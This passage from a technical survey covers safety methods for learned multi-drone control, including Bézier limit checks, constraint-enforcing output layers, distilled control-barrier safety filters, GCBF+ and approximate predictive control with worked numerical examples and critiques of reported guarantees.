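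The guarantee also stops at the end of each plan. A new plan arrives every 0.1 seconds, and nothing in the architecture makes it start where the drone is. The students learn to do this because all the teacher's trajectories start there. A different decoder could guarantee it by outputting a function F(t) and computing

p(t) = p₀ + v₀t + ½a₀t² + t³F(t),

where p₀, v₀ and a₀ are the drone's current position, velocity and acceleration. Whatever F is, the new plan then starts with the right values of all three.

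### Why the drones came too close

In real flights with the final version, the drones sometimes came within 1 m of each other, usually moved apart again, and never came closer than 0.8 m. With an earlier version, the drones drifted together during the flight until they were less than 0.4 m apart and a separate safety module switched them off.

The earlier student policies received an estimate of the load's motion, which a filter calculated from the positions of all three drones and the geometry of the cables. The estimate was accurate in simulation, but in the real system, errors in the drones' own positions and network delays made the estimated orientation of the load oscillate rapidly. The policies had not been trained on such noise. Although each plan they produced was still smooth, the plans changed abruptly from one step to the next, and the flight controllers could not track them.

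Noise was probably not the only cause, because the simulated drones converged too when Agarwal and colleagues twisted the load at random. For the final version, they measured the load with motion capture, removed its velocity from the input and added random forces and torques during training. They made these changes together, so the flights don't show how much each one helped.

The remaining breaches of 1 m have a more basic cause: a drone can't tell from the load's motion where the other drones are. Suppose two cables are attached 0.5 m apart and each carries a third of the load's weight, about 4.6 N. If each drone also pulls outwards with 1.2 N along the line between the attachment points, the cables lean apart and the drones are about 1 m from each other. If both reduce this pull to 0.6 N, they are only 0.76 m apart. The two outward pulls cancel in both cases, so the load hangs as before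 and the third drone observes no change. Each of the two drones can tell that its own cable is steeper, but not where the other has moved.

The student policies therefore keep the drones apart only by learning which formation the teacher uses for each movement of the load. This works on routes like those used in training. In simulation, Agarwal and colleagues trained one policy on routes where the load keeps a constant orientation and another on routes where it turns to face the direction of travel. When they tested each policy on the other's routes, the drones came within 0.4 m of each other every time. A third policy, trained on both kinds of route, failed on only one of the six routes, a figure of eight with a turning load. The 0.8 m separation in the real flights is therefore not a lower bound for other routes.

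### Consistent derivatives can still be too large

The decoder guarantees that velocity and acceleration match the position, but not that the drone can achieve them. For example, the trajectory p(t) = 0.1 sin(10t), with p in metres and t in seconds, is smooth and stays within 10 cm of its centre. Its speed peaks at 1 m/s, but its acceleration peaks at 10 m/s², five times the limit of 2 m/s² used in earlier examples.

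*Neural-Primitive* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a policy for a single drone that outputs the coefficients of a fifth-degree polynomial covering two seconds of flight. The polynomial's derivatives are consistent for the same reason as in the Delft decoder, but the paper claims only that the trajectories respect the drone's limits empirically.

Such limits are easier to check on a trajectory with control points, like those in Park and colleagues' planner. In a *Bézier curve*, the position at any moment is a weighted average of the control points, and the velocity is another Bézier curve. For a curve of degree m and duration T, the control points of the velocity are

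(m/T)(Pᵢ₊₁ − Pᵢ),

and those of the acceleration are

(m(m − 1)/T²)(Pᵢ₊₂ − 2Pᵢ₊₁ + Pᵢ).

The drone's velocity at any instant is a weighted average of the velocity control points, so if they are all within the speed limit, the drone is too. A *B-spline*, a chain of polynomial pieces that share control points, has the same property and also joins its pieces smoothly. The Delft decoder has no control points because its output is a general function of time. Software can test its acceleration at chosen moments but could miss a violation between them.

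Many planners apply these limits to each axis separately. A limit of 1 m/s per axis allows 1.7 m/s along a three-dimensional diagonal, so limiting total speed or thrust requires a different test. *Drone Navigation for Fast, Safe Emergency Response* (2026) squares the acceleration curve on each axis, adds the three results and bounds the coefficients of the sum. This is never stricter than bounding the length of every acceleration control point, because each coefficient of the sum is an average of products of those control points.

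### Slowing down can cause a collision

Suppose a drone hovers at x = 0 and a network proposes a cubic Bézier curve that takes it to x = 1 m in one second. The position control points are 0, 0, 1 and 1 m, so the drone starts and ends at rest. The velocity control points are 0, 3 and 0 m/s, and the acceleration control points are 6 and −6 m/s². With limits of 1 m/s on speed and 2 m/s² on acceleration, this trajectory fails both tests.

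The simplest fix is to keep the control points and lengthen the duration, so the drone follows the same path more slowly. Speed scales with 1/T and acceleration with 1/T², so the curve passes both tests at T = 3 s. *Handover-Aware URLLC UAV Trajectory Planning* (2025) explicitly separates the path's shape from its timing, using one Bézier curve for each.

Retiming is safe with respect to static obstacles because the path doesn't change, but it can cause a collision with a moving neighbour. Suppose a second drone flies at 1 m/s across the middle of the path, at x = 0.5 m, and gets there 1.5 seconds after the first drone starts. Under the original plan, the first drone has already arrived at x = 1 m by then, and the smallest distance between the two is 0.5 m. Under the three-second plan, the first drone is at x = 0.5 m after 1.5 seconds, so the two collide.

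| Duration (s) | Speed bound from control points (m/s) | Actual top speed (m/s) | Top acceleration (m/s²) | Smallest distance to neighbour (m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 1.5 | 6 | 0.50 |
| 1.73 | 1.73 | 0.87 | 2 | 0.40 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.67 | 0 |

The middle row shows that the drone didn't have to slow down so much. With a duration of 1.73 seconds, the trajectory respects both limits and passes the neighbour at a distance of 0.4 m, more than the required 0.3 m. The control-point test rejects it because the test's speed bound is twice the actual top speed. *Robust Trajectory Generation and Control for Quadrotor Motion Planning* (2025) calls such bounds overly conservative and instead checks the limits at sampled moments, which gives up the guarantee between those moments. Splitting the curve is a better remedy here. If the software divides it in the middle and computes control points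 for each half, the speed bound equals the actual top speed, and the 1.73-second trajectory passes the test.

Retiming therefore has to come before any check for conflicts with other drones. Under a protocol like Robust MADER, the drone would first adjust the duration, then publish the slower trajectory and wait while it is checked for conflicts. If the drone is already moving, tripling the duration of its plan also divides the planned starting speed by three, so the plan no longer matches the drone's actual speed. Moving the second control point further out corrects the speed but changes the path, which must then be checked against obstacles again.

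An optimiser can avoid these repairs by choosing the path and the duration together. *LoKiTO* (Gil, Cobano and colleagues, 2026) does this with the limits as penalty terms in the cost function. It reports more than 99.4 per cent compliance, but some violations remain, as expected with penalties.

### Output layers that enforce the limits

A network can have a last layer that turns any proposed trajectory into an allowed one, usually the closest, instead of relying on a check of the finished trajectory. This layer works like a safety filter, except that engineers can train the network through it. Most such layers need the constraints to be *convex*, meaning that any point on a straight line between two allowed outputs is also allowed. Speed and acceleration limits on control points meet this condition if the duration is fixed.

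*Πnet* (Grontas, Terpin et al., 2025) applies such a layer to whole fleets of vehicles. The layer limits position, speed, acceleration and jerk, and makes each trajectory obey the motion model and connect the given start and end states. It iterates toward the closest allowed trajectory. After any number of steps, the trajectory satisfies the motion model and the start and end states exactly, but it satisfies the limits only approximately until the calculation converges. In practice, setting slightly stricter limits can compensate for the remaining error.

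Other layers satisfy the constraints without having to converge, but accept fewer kinds of constraint. *CAffNet* (Zhao, Lee and colleagues, 2026) handles any number of linear constraints with explicit formulas. It computes one candidate for each combination of constraints, where a combination can include at most as many constraints as there are outputs, and chooses the closest candidate that satisfies all the constraints. A command with three components and 12 constraints has 298 combinations. A trajectory with 12 free coordinates and 30 constraints has about 194 million, so the method is practical at that size only if the constraints split into small groups, such as one per axis.

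*SOC-Net* (Oh, Min and colleagues, 2026) handles limits on the length of a vector, such as total thrust or total speed. Enforcing each limit requires solving at most one equation in one unknown, and the output stays within the limits even if the solver stops early. This guarantee holds only if the layer can correct each constraint independently. Speed limits on a Bézier curve meet this condition because each involves the difference between a different pair of neighbouring control points. Acceleration limits depend on the same differences, so the guarantee can cover either kind of limit on such a curve, but not both together.

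*Enforcing Ellipsoidal Constraints in Neural Networks with a Polynomial Safety Layer* (Findeisen, Hirt and colleagues, 2026) is the closest example to a drone policy that imitates a planner. The simulated drone flies through narrow mazes using lidar, and the policy's teacher is a predictive controller that has the map. A separate planner covers the route with overlapping ellipsoids, each a set of safe positions and velocities. The accelerations that keep the drone inside its current ellipsoid form an ellipse. The safety layer starts at the centre of this ellipse and moves in ten steps towards the allowed acceleration closest to the policy's command. Every step stays inside the ellipse, so stopping early would still give an allowed acceleration. The drone's path between two commands is a Bézier curve with three control points, so the method can constrain the whole path, not only its ends.

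Before Findeisen and colleagues trained the network, every flight without the layer hit a wall. With the layer, none hit a wall, but none reached the goal. With 10,000 training examples, 102 of 108 flights reached the goal when the network was trained through the layer, and 60 did when the layer was added afterwards. With more examples, adding the layer afterwards worked better, giving 102 arrivals compared with 90 and 96 for training through it. None of these filtered flights hit a wall. However, the guarantee applies only to undisturbed motion, and gusts pushed some drones out of their ellipsoids even though every command was allowed.

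### Why avoiding another drone is not convex

Convex regions work in a maze because the walls don't move. Grontas and colleagues leave collision avoidance for their fleets to future work. The positions that keep a drone far enough from a neighbour do not form a convex set. If the neighbour is at x = 0 and the minimum separation is 0.3 m, the drone may be at x = −0.3 m or x = 0.3 m, but not at the midpoint, where the neighbour is.

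A layer that moved the drone to the closest allowed position might also make it switch sides from one plan to the next. If the network proposed x = −0.01 m, the layer would output −0.3 m, and if it proposed 0.01 m, the layer would output 0.3 m. A 2 cm change in the proposal would therefore change the output by 60 cm.

*Self-Supervised Path Planning in Unstructured Environments via Global-Guided Differentiable Hard Constraint Projection* (2026) tries to enforce such constraints directly by replacing each obstacle's sharp outline with a smooth approximation. This rounds off the obstacle's corners, so a point just inside a corner can count as free. A parameter α controls the sharpness. With α = 20 per metre, the error at a right-angled corner is about 3.5 cm, which a safety margin can cover. A very large α reduces the error but can destabilise the optimisation.

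The usual convex substitute is a separating plane, as in Park and colleagues' planner. *AC-SMPC* (2026) similarly keeps a robot's corners and an obstacle's corners on opposite sides of a line. Given such a plane, any of the layers for linear constraints could keep a trajectory's control points on the correct side. But both drones have to use the same plane, and they need each other's positions to calculate it. The Delft student policies don't have those positions, so no output layer could enforce this constraint for them.

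The drones do all observe the load, which would allow a different constraint. Designers could divide the space around the load's centre into three vertical sectors of 120 degrees, one per drone, and require each drone to stay at least 0.5 m from the boundaries of its sector. Each allowed region is then a convex wedge whose tip is 0.58 m from the centre, and drones in different wedges are always at least 1 m apart. An output layer could enforce this without messages between drones, provided they track their trajectories accurately and agree on the load's position and heading. If two drones' estimates of the heading differ by 5 degrees, they place their shared boundary about 9 cm apart at a distance of 1 m from the centre, so the wedges would need a margin. The wedges would also restrict the formation, and would probably rule out manoeuvres like the planner's flight through the 0.8 m gap, in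 which the drones rearranged themselves and tilted the load by about 70 degrees.

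## Distilling a safety filter so that drones fly without it

The blended controllers, conflict checks and output layers described so far all have to run on the drones during flight. In *Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL*, Gadipudi, Sojoudi and Tomlin use a safety filter only during training. They train a policy to reproduce the filter's corrections, then fly it without the filter. Training one controller to reproduce another's outputs is called *distillation*. They also use the size of the imitation error to derive a limit on how close the drones can get to each other, but this requires more assumptions than a low training loss.

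### A filter as the teacher

The filter is centralised. Every 0.05 seconds it takes all the drones' positions and proposed velocities, and finds the nearest set of velocities that meets the barrier condition for every pair of drones, every obstacle and every wall. The number of pairs grows from 3 with three drones to 190 with twenty, so the computing time rises from 0.3 to 16.9 milliseconds, excluding data collection. The policy takes 0.6 milliseconds per drone at any team size and needs no messages.

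A policy learns less from a safety filter than from a planner, because the filter only corrects one command at one instant and doesn't provide a route to the goal, a smooth trajectory or a way out of a deadlock. The policy therefore has to learn to reach its goal through reinforcement learning. However, it is easier to check whether the policy has learned what matters for safety. The filter's condition is an explicit inequality, so any command either meets it or breaks it by a known amount, whereas a policy that deviates from a planner's trajectory may be just as safe or much less safe. The filter can usually also label states where two drones are already too close, because its condition then requires them to move apart.

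The simulated drones are discs of 0.15 m radius, so two touch when their centres are 0.3 m apart. The filter adds a margin of 0.2 m between drones and 0.075 m around obstacles. For two drones whose centres are d metres apart, the barrier function is h = d − 0.5, and they collide when h falls below −0.2. The constant α is 3 per second, so single integrators 0.7 m apart may approach each other at up to 0.6 m/s.

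### Why removing the filter fails

Suppose a drone is 0.1 m outside the margin of an obstacle, where the filter allows it to approach at 0.3 m/s. If the policy proposes 0.5, 1 or 2 m/s, the filter reduces the speed to 0.3 m/s. The drone moves the same way and receives the same reward in each case, so the reward does not teach the policy to propose a safe speed. Without the filter, a drone flying at 2 m/s would hit the obstacle in less than a tenth of a second.

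Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues call this *action aliasing* in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (2025). A common remedy is to subtract a penalty from the reward in proportion to the filter's correction, so that a correction of 2 m/s is penalized more than one of 0.5 m/s. But the filter also keeps the drones away from near-collisions, so the policy never trains in the states where it would have to avoid a collision by itself. A cloned policy has the same problem when its teacher rarely makes mistakes, and here the teacher prevents them altogether.

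Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025), in *CBF-RL*, measured the effect of removing a safety filter from a single simulated robot among obstacles. A policy trained with the filter on succeeded in 98.8 per cent of 1,000 test environments when the filter stayed on and in 38.7 per cent when it was off. A policy trained with no safety measures succeeded in 51.4 per cent, so the first policy had apparently learned to rely on the filter.

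Yang and colleagues then added a penalty for breaking the barrier condition and for needing a correction, much as *LEARN* does. This raised success without the filter to 92.7 per cent. Training with the penalty but no filter gave 91.9 per cent, a difference that could be due to chance. When the simulated motion included random disturbances, training with both gave 91.7 per cent, against 87.6 per cent with the penalty alone. Their theorem covers only robots whose filter is running, so these success rates are the evidence for safety without it.

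### Safe actions and staged near-collisions

Gadipudi and colleagues deal with aliasing by learning only from the commands that the drones executed after the filter's correction, so all the examples are safe. They use *implicit Q-learning*, a reinforcement learning method that estimates the value only of actions in the recorded data. The policy learns to reproduce the executed commands through behaviour cloning, with more weight on those that turned out better than expected.

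The training program supplies the missing states by generating 256 artificial situations for each update. In 40 per cent of them, drones are heading towards an obstacle, a wall or another drone within 0.6 m. The rest come from recorded flights, half of them with the positions randomly shifted. A simple reference controller proposes velocities for each situation, the filter corrects them, and the policy learns to output the corrected velocities.

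The reference controller steers each drone toward its goal and swerves it to the left when something within about 1 m is in the way. Two drones that meet head-on therefore swerve to opposite sides and pass each other. The policy can imitate this shared convention instead of having to average between left and right.

Unlike DAgger, this method never flies the policy into dangerous situations, and none of the training runs had a collision. A theorem guarantees this for single integrators. However, designers have to anticipate which situations the policy will get into, instead of discovering them by flying the policy as in DAgger.

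### From training loss to distance

For each constraint, the filter requires

a·u ≥ b,

where u lists the velocities of all the drones, a·u is the resulting rate of change of h, and b = −αh. If the policy outputs π instead, the *residual*

ν = max(0, b − a·π)

measures how much faster h falls than the condition allows. It is zero if the policy obeys the constraint.

Let y be the filter's label for the same state, and let e = |π − y| be the label error. Adding and subtracting a·y gives

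b − a·π = (b − a·y) + a·(y − π).

The first bracket is at most zero because the label itself obeys the constraint. The second term is at most |a| times e. So

ν ≤ |a|e,

where |a| is 1 for obstacles and walls and √2 for a pair of drones, since both of them move. If no command can satisfy all the constraints, the label breaks some of them too, and the bound needs an extra term for that.

The training loss L is the mean squared label error per drone, with velocities measured as a fraction of the top speed. For n drones, the typical (root-mean-square) label error is therefore the top speed times √(nL). One policy trained with five drones had a loss of 0.012. At a top speed of 2 m/s per axis, its typical label error is 2√0.06, or 0.49 m/s.

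The last step gets from the residual to the distance. For single integrators, a drone flies in a straight line between two commands, and a straight move never shortens a distance by more than its initial rate of change predicts. Over a time step Δt, this gives

h(next) ≥ (1 − αΔt)h − Δt ν.

With α = 3 and Δt = 0.05, the right-hand side is 0.85h − 0.05ν. The corresponding result in *CBF-RL* needs an extra allowance for the length of the time step, which the straight-line argument avoids.

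### Why errors do not accumulate

Suppose two drones are at the edge of their margin, so h = 0, and the policy then breaks the condition by 0.3 m/s at every step. After one step h may be as low as −1.5 cm, after two −2.8 cm and after three −3.9 cm. Each step adds another 1.5 cm to the shortfall, but the factor 0.85 removes 15 per cent of what has built up. The two effects balance at −10 cm, so the drones never get closer than 0.4 m.

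In general, h stays above −ν/α. The drones don't collide as long as the residual stays below α times the margin:

| Constraint | Margin (m) | Tolerated residual (m/s) |
|---|---|---|
| Two drones | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Drone and obstacle | 0.075 | 0.225 |

At an obstacle, a residual of twice the tolerated value could cause a collision within five steps (a quarter of a second). A brief lapse does less harm. A residual of 1 m/s for a single step reduces the clearance by 5 cm, and this loss shrinks to 1 cm within half a second if the policy satisfies the condition afterwards.

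By contrast, Ross and colleagues' bound for a cloned policy grows with the square of the number of steps. The difference comes from what the residual measures. When h is −10 cm, the barrier condition requires the drones to separate at 0.3 m/s, so under a policy with a residual of 0.3 m/s they must have stopped approaching each other by then. If they kept closing at 0.3 m/s, the residual would rise from 0.3 m/s at the edge of the margin to 0.6 m/s at 10 cm inside it and 0.9 m/s on contact. The residual-based bound therefore assumes that the policy reacts correctly inside the margin. The filtered flights contain no examples of this, which is why the staged flights matter so much.

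### What the probability bound is worth

Training makes the residual small on average over the sampled states. To turn this into a collision probability, Gadipudi and colleagues need a coverage assumption: in flight, the policy must not enter any set of states more than C times as often as training sampled it. For each constraint and each step, the probability of a collision is then at most

C × (mean squared residual in training) / (αρ)²,

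where ρ is the margin. For a whole flight, this has to be multiplied by the number of steps.

They measured C by running the trained single-integrator policies. It was at most 0.83 for obstacles and walls and up to 8 for pairs of drones. The five-drone policy had a typical residual of 0.05 m/s in training, so the bound for an obstacle is 0.83 × 0.05²/0.225², or about 4 per cent per step. An episode can last 1,000 steps, and over that many steps the bound is far above 100 per cent, which makes it uninformative.

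The bound is looser when it uses the training loss instead of the measured residual. The label error of 0.49 m/s gives a bound of almost 400 per cent for a single step. Even with one obstacle, guaranteeing a risk below 1 per cent per episode this way would require a label error under 1 mm/s. The policy actually collided in 0.7 per cent of episodes. At these values the training loss does not certify the safety of the policy, contrary to what Gadipudi and colleagues write. Measuring C also requires flying the policy without its filter, and anyone who does that can count the collisions directly.

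The loss is still useful during development. Across 21 single-integrator policies, its rank correlation with the collision rate was 0.86. Average residuals are less reliable for comparing different methods, because collisions come from short, large violations that barely change the average. In flight, a CBF-RL policy had an average residual of 0.04 m/s and collided in 22 per cent of episodes, while the five-drone distilled policy had an average residual of 0.05 m/s and collided in 0.7 per cent.

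Coverage is also the assumption most likely to fail when conditions change. When the same five-drone policy flew in teams of 16, its typical in-flight residual rose from 0.05 to 0.17 m/s, and 16 per cent of episodes had a collision.

### A neighbour's intentions

The filter uses every drone's proposed velocity, but a drone with local sensing doesn't have access to the other drones' proposals. Suppose drones A and B face each other 0.7 m apart, where their closing speed is limited to 0.6 m/s, and A proposes to approach at 0.5 m/s. If B also proposes 0.5 m/s, the total is 0.4 m/s over the limit. The filter subtracts 0.2 m/s from each, so A's training label is 0.3 m/s. If B proposes 1 m/s instead, the excess is 0.9 m/s and A's label is only 0.05 m/s.

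A receives the same observation in both cases. If the cases are equally likely, A minimizes its expected squared error by outputting the average, 0.175 m/s. That output is wrong by 0.125 m/s every time, and more training can't remove the error.

A command can be safe without matching the label. Gadipudi and colleagues split the allowed closing speed in half, so that two drones, A and B, may each approach at up to 0.3 m/s. If both comply, they close at no more than 0.6 m/s, whatever the other intends. No two drones collide as long as each exceeds its half by less than 0.3 m/s, which is half the tolerated residual. A drone can evaluate its half from its own command and its distance to the neighbour, so it could also monitor this condition in flight.

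The split makes the drones more cautious. If B hovers, the filter would let A approach at 0.5 m/s, but A's half still limits it to 0.3 m/s. The split also relies on every drone following the rule. If B breaks the rule and flies toward A at 1 m/s, it exceeds its half by 0.7 m/s and the guarantee no longer holds.

The half-share rule also sets a minimum sensing radius. At 2.5 m, the radius used for single integrators, each drone's half of the condition allows 3.0 m/s. This is above its top speed of 2.83 m/s (2 m/s on both axes), so a neighbour further away cannot restrict it yet. With a radius below about 2.4 m, a drone could break its half of the condition for a neighbour it had not detected. The policy uses attention to combine everything within the radius, with no cap on the number of neighbours.

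### Double integrators

When the command is an acceleration, the bound on the residual in terms of label error still holds, but the labels are less reliable. A drone may already be moving too fast to satisfy the barrier condition within its acceleration limits. The filter then allows a heavily penalized violation, and the policy learns a command that violates the condition.

The residual also guarantees less about distance. The condition now depends on the drone's approach speed, which changes between commands when the drone flies past an obstacle, because the direction to the obstacle turns. In a simulation designed to provoke this, the drone lost between 0.08 and 0.10 m of its 0.1 m clearance margin, while drones flying straight at the obstacle lost none.

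The theorem for double integrators includes an allowance for this effect. With the study's settings and its smallest obstacle, the allowance is 9 cm at 1 m/s and 44 cm at 2 m/s. At 1 m/s, that leaves 1 cm of the margin for the policy's errors. At 2 m/s, the allowance exceeds the margin, so the theorem guarantees nothing. More frequent commands would reduce the allowance, but at 20 commands per second, Gadipudi and colleagues rely on measurements for double integrators.

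### Results in simulation

In most tests, the drones started on a circle of 4 m radius and had to reach the opposite side, so they all met among the obstacles in the middle. There were six settings: one drone with four obstacles, three drones with two obstacles, and three drones with four obstacles, each tested with single- and double-integrator dynamics. Each setting had 300 episodes, 100 for each of three training runs.

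With local sensing and no filter, the drones had no collisions in any of the 1,800 episodes, and between 93 and 100 per cent of them reached their goals. Policies that observed the whole scene did worse in the hardest setting, which had three drones and four obstacles. Drones there hit obstacles, but never each other, in 7 per cent of episodes with single integrators and 8 per cent with double integrators. Those drones cut into the margin when two obstacles left only a narrow gap, whereas drones with local sensing waited.

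The network is a likelier explanation than local sensing for the safety difference that Gadipudi and colleagues report, although they conclude that local sensing is safer. The two versions they compared used different networks, and only the local one had attention. When they gave the attention network an unlimited sensing radius, it had no collisions in the same setting for double integrators. The network is similarly the likelier explanation in Huang and colleagues' comparison of drones that saw two neighbours with drones that saw all of them.

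The main baseline was CBF-RL, adapted to teams. It did as well as distillation for one single-integrator drone with local sensing. With three double-integrator drones, four obstacles and local sensing, it collided in 44 per cent of episodes, and only 11 per cent of the drones arrived. Even with its filter left on, at most 13 per cent arrived. Its penalty discourages drones from approaching anything, and in this scene every route passes close to something. These results are better evidence about the adaptation than about the original method, which Yang and colleagues designed for a single robot and trained with a different algorithm.

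Gadipudi and colleagues removed one part of the method at a time to find out which part matters. They also tried *soft actor-critic* (SAC), a standard reinforcement learning method that does estimate the value of untried actions. All the policies in the table trained with three double integrators and flew without a filter. The tests with 16 drones had two obstacles instead of four.

| Training method | Collisions, 3 drones (% of episodes) | Goals reached, 3 drones (%) | Collisions, 16 drones (% of episodes) | Goals reached, 16 drones (%) |
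|---|---|---|---|---|
| Implicit Q-learning and distillation | 0 | 93.4 | 7.0 | 99.6 |
| Distillation only | 0 | 93.2 | 2.0 | 92.6 |
| Implicit Q-learning only | 8.0 | 99.9 | 100 | 99.9 |
| SAC and distillation | 0 | 95.4 | 13.0 | 99.6 |
| SAC only | 98.3 | 100 | 100 | 99.7 |

Learning from executed safe actions reduced collisions from 98 to 8 per cent with three drones, but made no difference with 16. Most of the safety gain came from the staged near-collisions. With 16 drones, pure imitation of the filter was the safest method, and adding the reinforcement learning term increased both arrivals and collisions. Doubling the weight on distillation reduced collisions among the 16 drones from 7.0 to 1.3 per cent without reducing arrivals.

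The sensing radius had no clear effect. With 16 drones, policies trained with radii of 1.5, 2.0, 2.5 and 3.0 m and with an unlimited radius collided in 13, 12, 16, 7 and 13 per cent of episodes, respectively. Two drones meeting at 2 m/s each and braking at 6 m/s² need about 1.2 m, so even the shortest radius left them room to stop.

Without retraining, the three-drone policies flew in teams of up to 20, with two obstacles. Teams of up to eight drones had no collisions in any episode. With random starts and goals, the collision rate stayed below 1 per cent for up to 16 drones and reached 3.3 per cent at 20. On the circle, where all the drones meet in the middle, collisions appeared in teams of more than 12. Most collisions were with obstacles, which have the smaller margin.

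### What zero collisions can prove

If an event has probability p per episode, the probability of not seeing it in n episodes is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5 per cent when p is about 3/n. So if n episodes pass without a collision, the true collision rate is below 3/n with 95 per cent confidence. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends this *rule of three* for drug trials that observe no side effects, and warns that such a result does not show that the drug is free of them.

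For 300 episodes, the limit on the collision rate is 1 per cent, so a team that makes the same crossing 100 times a day could still average one collision a day. Pooling all 1,800 episodes lowers the limit to 0.17 per cent, but only for the average over six settings. Three of these are easier because they use a single-integrator model, and two because they have a single drone.

The rule also treats the episodes as independent draws from one source, but each set of 300 comes from just three training runs, so the rule supports a claim only about those three policies. A fourth run could produce a less safe policy, since three good runs out of three are compatible with a failure rate of up to 63 per cent of training runs.

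### Flights without the filter

Gadipudi and colleagues flew the double-integrator policies on three and five Crazyflie quadrotors at a fixed height. They shrank the arena to 3.75 m and slowed the drones to at most about 0.4 m/s per axis. Motion capture supplied the positions, and a laptop computed each drone's command from what that drone would have sensed.

In 17 of 18 flights, every drone reached its goal without contact. The smallest distance between the centres of two drones in these flights was 0.18 m, and their propellers touch at 0.13 m. In the remaining flight, the obstacles stood in a tight row, and the policy steered two drones into each other in the opening. The drones followed their commands to within 2.4 cm almost all the time, so tracking error did not cause the collision.

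The policy also padded the obstacles in the flights, treating buckets with a radius of 0.16 m as if their radius were 0.30 m. In four flights, a drone's simulated outline overlapped one of these enlarged circles, which would have counted as a collision in simulation. One contact in 18 flights is compatible with a true contact rate of up to 24 per cent at the same confidence level, so the flights mainly show that the policy transfers to real drones.

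### GCBF+: learning the barrier as well

The filter above uses a hand-written barrier function, and only the policy is a network. In *GCBF+*, Zhang and colleagues train a barrier function and a policy together. This policy also learns to imitate a centralised safety filter, but the filter uses the current version of the learned barrier. Safety can therefore fail because the policy deviates from the filter or because the barrier is invalid.

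A simple goal-seeking controller provides the command that the filter corrects. The barrier is trained on examples of safe and unsafe states. A state is labeled safe if the current policy then flies 32 steps, about a second, without a collision. An earlier version, *Neural Graph Control Barrier Functions Guided Distributed Collision-avoidance Multi-agent Control* (2023), treated every state without a collision as safe, even if the drones were already moving too fast to avoid one. Looking ahead avoids most of this error, but safety dropped when the look-ahead was only four steps.

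Training the policy and the filter together can also avoid a conflict between them. In *Runtime Safety Filtering for Learned Small UAS Separation Policies under GNSS Degradation* (2026), researchers added a hand-designed barrier filter to a finished policy for small drones. The filter intervened in encounters that the policy would have resolved by itself, and at one setting the combination was less safe than the policy alone. The policy could choose from only a few discrete actions, so the filter could make only coarse corrections.

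The sensing radius in *GCBF+* is 0.5 m for drones of 0.05 m radius, or ten drone radii. The distillation study uses about 17 drone radii for single integrators. Zhang and colleagues assume that the *GCBF+* radius leaves enough room to react, rather than deriving it from speed and braking power. *GCBF+* doesn't cap the number of neighbours, so its network accepts all of the roughly 90 drones that could fit within 0.5 m in a plane without touching.

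Their theorem covers teams of any size. A drone's barrier value depends only on what is within its sensing radius, and only a limited number of drones fit there without colliding. If the barrier condition holds for every possible neighbourhood, it holds however many drones are in the team. The condition also involves the neighbours' commands, so all the drones have to run the same policy, but they don't have to exchange messages.

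In simulation, Zhang and colleagues trained with eight drones and tested with up to 1,024. In the densest tests, more than 80 per cent of the drones avoided collisions. With more space and 128 obstacles, over 98 per cent both stayed safe and reached their goals. These rates count drones, whereas the distillation study counts episodes. Among 1,024 drones, a safety rate of 80 per cent means that about 200 collide in an average run, and a rate of 98 per cent means that about 20 do. The theorem rules out collisions when its conditions hold, so those conditions did not hold in the tests.

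Six real Crazyflie drones exchanged positions 32 times without a collision. By the rule of three, the true collision rate could be up to about 9 per cent per exchange. A ground computer ran the policy, as in the distillation study.

### A learned barrier and a proved one

Even a training loss of zero would not prove that the theorem's condition holds, because training checks only sampled states. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that proving the condition for their networks is "difficult, if not impossible". *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation* (2025) identifies the computation such proofs require as the main drawback of learned barriers, and reduces it by replacing the exact conditions with simpler, stricter ones.

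For double integrators, Zhang and colleagues also tested a hand-designed barrier that has a safety proof and accounts for braking distance. The drones braked as hard as they could whenever the barrier's filter found no solution. Close to 100 per cent of them stayed safe, but many never reached their destinations because they kept braking. The few collisions probably came from the time between commands, which that proof also ignores.

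*Discrete GCBF Proximal Policy Optimization for Multi-agent Safe Optimal Control* (Zhang, So and colleagues, 2025) starts from a function, V, that is a valid barrier by definition. For a given policy, V is the worst constraint violation that will ever occur from the current state onwards. A negative V means that some clearance always remains. As the drones fly, V can only stay the same or fall, because the future from the next step on is part of the future from this one. If V starts at or below zero, the drones will never violate the constraints.

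The method works without a model of the drones' dynamics or a ready-made goal-seeking controller, both of which *GCBF+* needs. The safety rate was close to 100 per cent in three different simulators. But computing V exactly would require simulating every possible flight to its end, so the method trains a network to estimate V from a limited number of flights. The proof doesn't cover this estimate.

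## Approximate predictive control: error margins and retained solvers

A *predictive controller* is a planner that optimises a short plan, executes its first command and then plans again. Its constraints cover separation, obstacle clearance and kinodynamic limits, whereas the barrier-function bound for distilled filters covers only distances. Researchers have carried these constraints over to neural networks in two ways. Some design the controller to tolerate the network's errors, so that the network can control the drones on its own. Others keep part of the controller running to check or correct the network's output.

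### Planning with room for error

*Learning an Approximate Model Predictive Controller with Guarantees* (Hertneck, Köhler and colleagues, 2018) sets out the first approach. If the network's command never differs from the controller's by more than ε, flying the network is the same as flying the controller with a disturbance of at most ε on its command. If the controller is provably safe under every such disturbance, its proof, including recursive feasibility, also holds for the network.

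To withstand the disturbance, the controller plans with tightened constraints. Suppose a drone is modeled as a double integrator and its acceleration may be off by up to ε = 0.1 m/s². After t seconds its position may be off by up to ½εt², which is 5 cm after one second and 20 cm after two. The plan must keep that much extra distance from obstacles at each time, and it must leave 0.1 m/s² of the acceleration limit unused.

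This calculation assumes that nothing corrects the deviation. Hertneck and colleagues' tightening grows more slowly because it allows for feedback. If the drone accelerates back towards its plan at 4 m/s² per metre of position error, plus 4 m/s² per m/s of velocity error, the deviation never exceeds 2.5 cm, however long the horizon. The feedback uses some of the acceleration available to the drone.

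Hertneck and colleagues tested the method on a simulated chemical reactor with two state variables. They allowed an error of 0.0051 in a coolant flow that ranges from 0 to 2, or about 0.25 per cent of that range. The controller has a prediction horizon of 180 steps, and by the end of it the tightening removes about 27 per cent of the permitted range. An older method, which assumes that deviations grow as fast as the dynamics allow, would have required an error below 10⁻⁴¹.

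### How many test runs the bound needs

A low training error doesn't show that the error stays below ε everywhere. Hertneck and colleagues therefore run the trained network in simulation from random starting states and solve the original optimisation problem at every state it visits. A run passes if the network stays within ε of the controller at every step. If a fraction m of p independent runs pass, *Hoeffding's inequality* guarantees with confidence 1 − δ that the true probability of passing is at least

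m − √(ln(2/δ)/(2p)).

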